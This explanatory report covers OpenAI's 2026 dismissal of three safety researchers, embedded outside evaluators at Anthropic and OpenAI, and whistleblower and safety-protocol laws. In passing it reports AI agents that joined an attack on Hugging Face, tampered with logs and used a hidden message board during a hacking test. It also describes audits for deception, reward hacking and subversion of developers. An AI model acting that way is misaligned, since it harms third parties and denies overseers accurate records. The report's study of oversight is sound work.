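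The letter also mentions rumours about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. The researchers say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them, so they never had a chance to answer it.

The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. They may have broken a real rule, and the company may still have treated them more harshly than it would have treated less troublesome colleagues. The best test would be how OpenAI treated others who did the same things. If several employees used Signal with evaluators and kept their jobs, OpenAI enforced its rule selectively.

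OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable, and publishing the evidence might reveal the secrets it wants to protect. But it could show the evidence to an independent body such as the Safety and Security Committee, which could hear the researchers' answers and announce whether the evidence supported dismissal, without releasing details.

### Why the secrets matter to both sides

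Safety staff need outsiders because a company is badly placed to judge its own failures. METR and Redwood found out how many agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Even a state government may struggle to find out more. The Attorney General of California alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

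OpenAI also has secrets worth stealing. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes years of internal warnings that too many employees could read technical details of projects they didn't work on. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The arrest came after the dismissals, so it can't explain them, but it shows that the threat from insiders wasn't just an excuse for them.

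Model designs are especially hard to protect because a researcher can explain one in a short conversation, whereas stealing a model's weights means moving an enormous file. A leak can also make AI more dangerous if competitors copy a design that nobody can monitor, which was Pachocki's worry in September.

But the design largely determines whether a model will write its reasoning down at all. An evaluator who can't learn about the design may check today's monitoring thoroughly and have no warning that it will fail on the next model. Anthropic has the same difficulty. When it announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access", it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures.

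### What written rules would contain

Anthropic's exclusion may be too broad, but an employee can at least tell what it covers. A complete set of rules for talking to evaluators would also include:

- the people and organisations that staff may talk to, and on which subjects
- approved channels, with a rule on how long to keep messages
- a named person who clears documents for sharing, a deadline for the answer and a record of it
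- a way to report an accidental disclosure without losing one's job for a first honest mistake
- somebody outside the project under examination who settles disputes over access
- written reasons for any dismissal over a disclosure, and a right to have a board committee review it

Such rules would have settled much of this dispute in advance. Korbak would have known from a list of permitted channels whether he could use Signal, and a record of clearance would have shown whether Balesni had permission to share his proposal. The rules would have done little for Wang, who needed the IT department to remove access when asked.

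Unclear rules also deter people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher would lose $2m in shares if the company dismissed her, and she thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal. Her expected loss from the conversation is $40,000, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. A written rule that cut the risk to 0.1% would reduce her expected loss to $2,000. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be rational even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the people who stayed can't tell which conduct to avoid.

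OpenAI insists that its policies on sensitive information are clear. It may well have had a clear general policy but no specific one for a kind of investigation it had never seen before. In its reply of 9 October, the company promised contracts with outside assessors but no rules for staff, and it doesn't appear to have published any such rules since.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of NPR's report, the November agreements allow assessors to hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and require them to involve management before they speak to anybody else.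 An employee who hasn't been approved therefore can't easily tell an assessor about a problem without a manager finding out.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers earlier, in April 2024, after an internal investigation into leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time there. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about future safety and security measures. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he described as normal practice at the company.

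Aschenbrenner believes OpenAI really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board, and Mowshowitz finds this credible. Aschenbrenner had warned colleagues in 2023 that the Chinese authorities could get hold of OpenAI's technology, so he was not careless about secrecy in general.

Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles Balesni's. Each man says he removed sensitive information from a document before showing it to outside researchers and followed the norms of the time. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, so others could judge whether it deserved dismissal. Mowshowitz points out that this made the company look worse, and suggests that it may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals.

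Similar cases naturally raise suspicion, but they could occur even if nobody wanted to silence critics. Safety researchers have more reason than most engineers to discuss their work with outsiders, so a strict secrecy rule will affect them more often even if managers apply it evenly. In another ambiguous case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who describe the case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

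In 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later accused Microsoft of bypassing the joint safety board, refused to sign with nearly $2m at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That change gave former staff more freedom to criticise OpenAI, but they still had a duty of confidentiality. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts. Many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They also asked companies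 to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An evaluator such as METR could serve as that organisation. Two years later, according to Korbak, OpenAI gave his communication with METR as a reason for dismissing him.

### Whether the law would protect them

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law written for this situation. It includes whistleblower protections for employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a federal equivalent.

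| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | Substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, as well as security flaws and breaches of federal law |
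| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Recipients include Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with temporary court orders and legal fees available | Reinstatement and double back pay |

The three probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since their job was to assess and reduce such risks. But METR isn't among the recipients because it is a private organisation, and neither is Greenblatt. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, this part of SB 53 wouldn't protect him. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the federal bill, doesn't list private evaluators as protected recipients either.

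Korbak would have a better claim if OpenAI dismissed him for what he said inside the company. He believes it did, because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its models think. Under SB 53, he would have to show that a protected warning probably contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, and would have to show a court what it has so far kept private.

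His main difficulty would be the type of danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1bn in damage. Poor monitorability makes other dangers harder to notice, but a court might not consider it a specific danger in itself. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's wording, partly because courts have applied the same standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

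A legislature could close the gap by adding evaluators to the list of recipients. If the change covered any private group, an employee could pass secrets to a friend and call it a safety disclosure. A safer change would cover only organisations that have signed confidentiality terms with the developer or that a regulator has approved.

### Congress and the letter to Altman

The federal bill has had support from both parties but has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and his office later announced that 22 groups had endorsed it in a letter to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still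 pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Broader legislation has also been slow. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that senators might fail to introduce a joint bill before the November election. A House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, contains its own whistleblower protections. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Depending on the final wording, the override could put SB 53's protections in doubt.

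On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November.

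In the letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, executives heard the safety concerns but put the schedule first.

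While in the minority, the Democrats could ask OpenAI for answers but couldn't compel them. They won majorities in both chambers in November, and some have already promised to subpoena technology companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January 2027, a committee could demand the file on the three dismissals, including any records explaining what OpenAI meant by a breach of trust beyond the letter.

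## Outside evaluators and laws that hold developers to their policies

Outside evaluators working inside a company may see a safety problem while managers can still act on it, whereas a congressional subpoena usually arrives long after the decision it concerns. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let in such evaluators. California and the European Union have legal rules on written safety protocols, and New York's take effect in January 2027. But evaluators need the developer's consent to get in, and the American laws mostly hold a developer to promises it wrote itself.

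### How an outsider can help an inside team

An outsider can confirm what a safety team has found. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the team has a test that flags 90% of dangerous models but also 20% of harmless ones. If the test flags this model, the manager should raise the estimate to about 33%. If an outsider's independent, equally accurate test also flags it, the estimate should rise to about 69%. The second result would add almost nothing if the outsider had only rerun the team's test, because a rerun would produce the same errors.

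An outside test is more useful if the developer can't train its model to pass it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work in which Google could not see an outside evaluator's test prompts.

Outsiders can also check the team's written reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and marks the conclusions that depend on evidence the public can't see. That evidence included internal research tests, monitoring and a staff survey, all of which the report only summarised. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

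Outside evaluators can also help by publishing findings that a company's managers want to keep quiet, which safety staff can rarely do. Until recently, most evaluators couldn't do so either. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

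A published warning also makes the safety team harder to ignore. Executives who overrule their own staff in private may never have to explain why, but once an outside evaluator publishes the same concern, customers, regulators and courts can ask why the company went ahead.

Outside evaluation can also hurt a safety team. Suppose the team's test flags the model in the example and the outsider's test finds nothing. If the outsider had a fair chance of finding the danger, the manager's estimate should fall from 33% to about 6%, lower than where it started. If the outsider had too little access to find anything, the estimate should stay at 33%, but the manager can still cite the independent report against the safety team.

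### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld information. Readers would still have to decide whom to believe, because neither side can show them the redacted passage. But Anthropic can't remove material quietly, which is how management usually hides a safety team's findings.

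According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may help safety staff more than the laptops do, because an employee worried about a test can mention it to an evaluator without first working out whether the conversation is allowed, unless it involves one of the excluded subjects.

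METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

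SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. So for now, SecureBio would need Anthropic's permission to publish an unwelcome finding about biological weapons, one of the dangers Anthropic's policy treats most seriously. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face.

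Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly pressed developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

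Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily contact but fits the examiners' authority much less well. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic picked METR, and no American law would stop it from ending the arrangement. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid publishing a harsh report. Nothing suggests that METR has softened a report, but an outsider would have trouble telling if it had.

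### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published a document describing what it wanted these evaluators to do. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document listed four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area was the safety cases for training, internal use and release. Assessors would check whether the evidence held up, whether training methods rewarded deception, and whether the team had followed the conditions in its own safety case. Another area was the safeguards, which assessors would attack with partial knowledge of how the system works. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

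OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Calling all four "embedded assessors" obscures large differences between them.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, the largest assignment for which OpenAI or an assessor has announced a team and a length. In a post that quotes both organisations' terms, Mowshowitz lists four claims they will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim covers much of what Korbak worked on before OpenAI dismissed him.

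METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, sample the model at different stages of training and read the monitoring records. A broader assessment of the monitors depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the current assignment is narrower than METR's proposal for such work.

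Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses after a model's main training to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure a model is scored on). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

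Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives Goodfire few opportunities to contradict OpenAI.

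The table compares these agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | Roughly that of internal risk assessors; no customer data, privileged information or architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
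| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Length not announced | Models from several stages of the run, and its records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
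| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Six weeks, then a planned follow-up | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Transluce controls the report; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Length not announced | "Deep access" to models and systems | Findings as the work progresses |

### The September pledge and the November terms

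Nobody needs to guess whether Transluce has the access Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Chat messages may show what a formal record of a decision leaves out, such as who objected and what happened next. In the Hugging Face incident, an assessor who could read such messages might have found the late-May discussion of the agents' activity that never reached the right people.

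Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on the company's approved list, and it can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which is better than saying nothing. An assessor can also still use a tip to decide where to look.

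All three dismissed researchers criticised the terms. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and that OpenAI was quietly backing out of an awkward promise. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he watched outsiders negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly promised the access. According to Mowshowitz, the three argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support most of what they say about access.

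Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. A manager who wanted to keep a file from an assessor could probably fit it into one of these broad categories. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI responds that embedded assessment has no standards yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The company also has a real secrecy problem, as the arrest of one of its engineers in October showed. A company that has never let outsiders into its research systems has good reason to start with a few people and a narrow task. This defence would be stronger if Altman had promised a pilot.

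The agreements are still a large improvement on what came before. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was extended from two days to six, which gave its three investigators at most 18 working days on site in total, while six people from Apollo will have roughly 500. The earlier investigators were so short of time that they handed much of the reading to AI agents, and Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More people with more time should be able to read the important records themselves.

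Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most serious gap, because a safety team needs that check when managers bypass a rule it wrote. In September, OpenAI had said it wanted assessors to ask part of this question, whether teams keep to the conditions of their safety cases. METR's assignment at Anthropic does include the company's practices.

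Under its terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. This could matter more than Transluce's short stay suggests, because it gives the SSC a source of information besides OpenAI's own safety teams, at least on alignment tests. The restriction on publishing results about internal-only models doesn't keep those results from the committee.

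The dispute comes partly from the phrase "employee-like access", since what employees can see varies widely with their role. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, now runs AVERI, which launched in January 2026. According to MINT Research, AVERI's founding framework for auditing AI developers defines four levels of assurance. If Altman had promised a level on a scale like that, outsiders could have checked in November whether he had kept his word.

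### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

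A company that has made several voluntary promises can choose which one to be judged by. In its November announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI described the Accord as a commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The four agreements plausibly meet that description, as Mowshowitz concedes. He also notes that OpenAI cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge, which was 17 days older and much more demanding.

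The Accord could still help a safety team a little, because an executive who wants to cancel an outside review now has to explain why the company is departing from an agreement its leaders signed at the White House. But a government that wants the industry to move quickly is unlikely to press the company on this.

### What the laws require

Developers can't withdraw from laws as they can from these promises. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500m and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

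The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, must show in other ways that they comply.

The table leaves out a fourth measure, Illinois's SB 315, because its current terms are unconfirmed.

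| | SB 53 (California) | EU code of practice | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | Yes, on the developer's website | Full text to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes |
| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign | Yes |
| Named responsibility | No named post, but the protocol must describe internal governance | Responsibilities at every level, with a senior executive who monitors risk | Internal governance practices |
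| Outside audit | No; the developer must describe how it uses outside assessors | Independent outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | No |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 72 hours |
| Revisions | Yearly review; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Yearly assessment; a changelog with reasons; updates to the AI Office within five business days | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
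| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |

None of the three requires an audit of whether the company as a whole keeps to its protocol. The EU code comes closest, because its signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators to test a model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search. When evaluators are brought in, they focus much more on the model than on the company's decisions about it.

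An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have required yearly outside audits and banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own policies allowed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but amendments removed it.

The incident-reporting rules also have gaps for problems that safety staff might most want an outsider to hear about. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tampered with logs and used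 a hidden message board during a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether each part of that definition applies. The EU code is clearer because it gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

Fines under SB 53 may be too small to sway a rich company. The launch manager who weighed $50m of expected harm against $60m for a month's delay would still launch even if a $1m fine were certain, because it would raise the expected cost of launching to only $51m. California would have to prove ten separate violations, each fined $1m, to make the two options equal.

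European fines can be much larger. If the same developer had $40bn in yearly turnover, the maximum would be $1.2bn. A 1% chance of paying that would add $12m to the manager's expected cost of releasing the model now, raising it to $62m, and the manager would delay the release. This assumes that the manager takes the threat seriously, and the European Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026.

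The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

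OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant. But when the law binds a company to its own text, the company gains from vague wording, since it can choose the reading that lets a launch go ahead. The company's lawyers now have a legal reason to stop a safety team from drafting a precise protocol, though the team also has a legal reason to draft one.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. ITPro doesn't mention SB 53 in its account of the suit, so the case may not settle what that law means. But the state can ask a judge to order the release of documents, which no embedded evaluator can do.

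### The freedom to rewrite the policy

Laws that require developers to follow their own policies have a weakness, because developers can change the policies. Under SB 53, for example, a safety team could report on 1 March that a new model has crossed a threshold and lacks the safeguards the protocol requires. Managers could raise the threshold on 2 March, and the company could release the model on 3 March. It would have until 1 April to publish the new protocol and its reasons for the change, and it would have followed its written policy throughout. The RAISE Act, as amended, would allow the same thing.

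Anthropic's own rules are stricter than the law on this point because they require it to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by the day that version takes effect. Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause. It also dropped a 2023 commitment on advance warning tests, a change that Obsolete uncovered in 2025.

The law may not cover the document that contains a company's firmest promises. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, so it can treat the RSP as voluntary. OpenAI has a companion to its Preparedness Framework, and says it will update the companion as its processes and the regulations change. For models used only inside the company, the companion applies only where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Keeping the documents separate is reasonable, because a company that could be sued over every ambition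 would publish fewer of them. But a safety team may then find that the rule it wants to cite is in a document the law doesn't cover.

The European code makes it harder for developers to weaken their safety frameworks by rewriting them. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least as good as the state of the art and explain each change to the AI Office, which sees the unredacted text. If a developer lowers a threshold, the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk still applies, and the Commission can decide that the new version falls short. But signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the AI Office has to be willing to challenge a technical judgement by people who know the model much better.

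In California, safety staff get some protection when a developer publishes its reasons for changing a safety policy. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. If managers announced that they had raised a threshold because of better evidence, but the safety team's records showed that they had raised it because of a launch date, the announcement could break the law. Staff who assess catastrophic risks could take those records to the attorney general under the law's whistleblower provisions.

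A small change to these laws would help more. Legislators could bar companies from applying a weakened protocol to any model already in testing when they adopt it. In the example, the company could still raise its threshold on 2 March, but the waiting model would have to meet the old one. This would sometimes delay a harmless model because the old rule was badly drafted. The law could allow exceptions for such cases, provided someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an approved evaluator, had to agree. OpenAI's terms with the state attorneys general contain a milder version of this idea, because they give California notice before the SSC's powers change.
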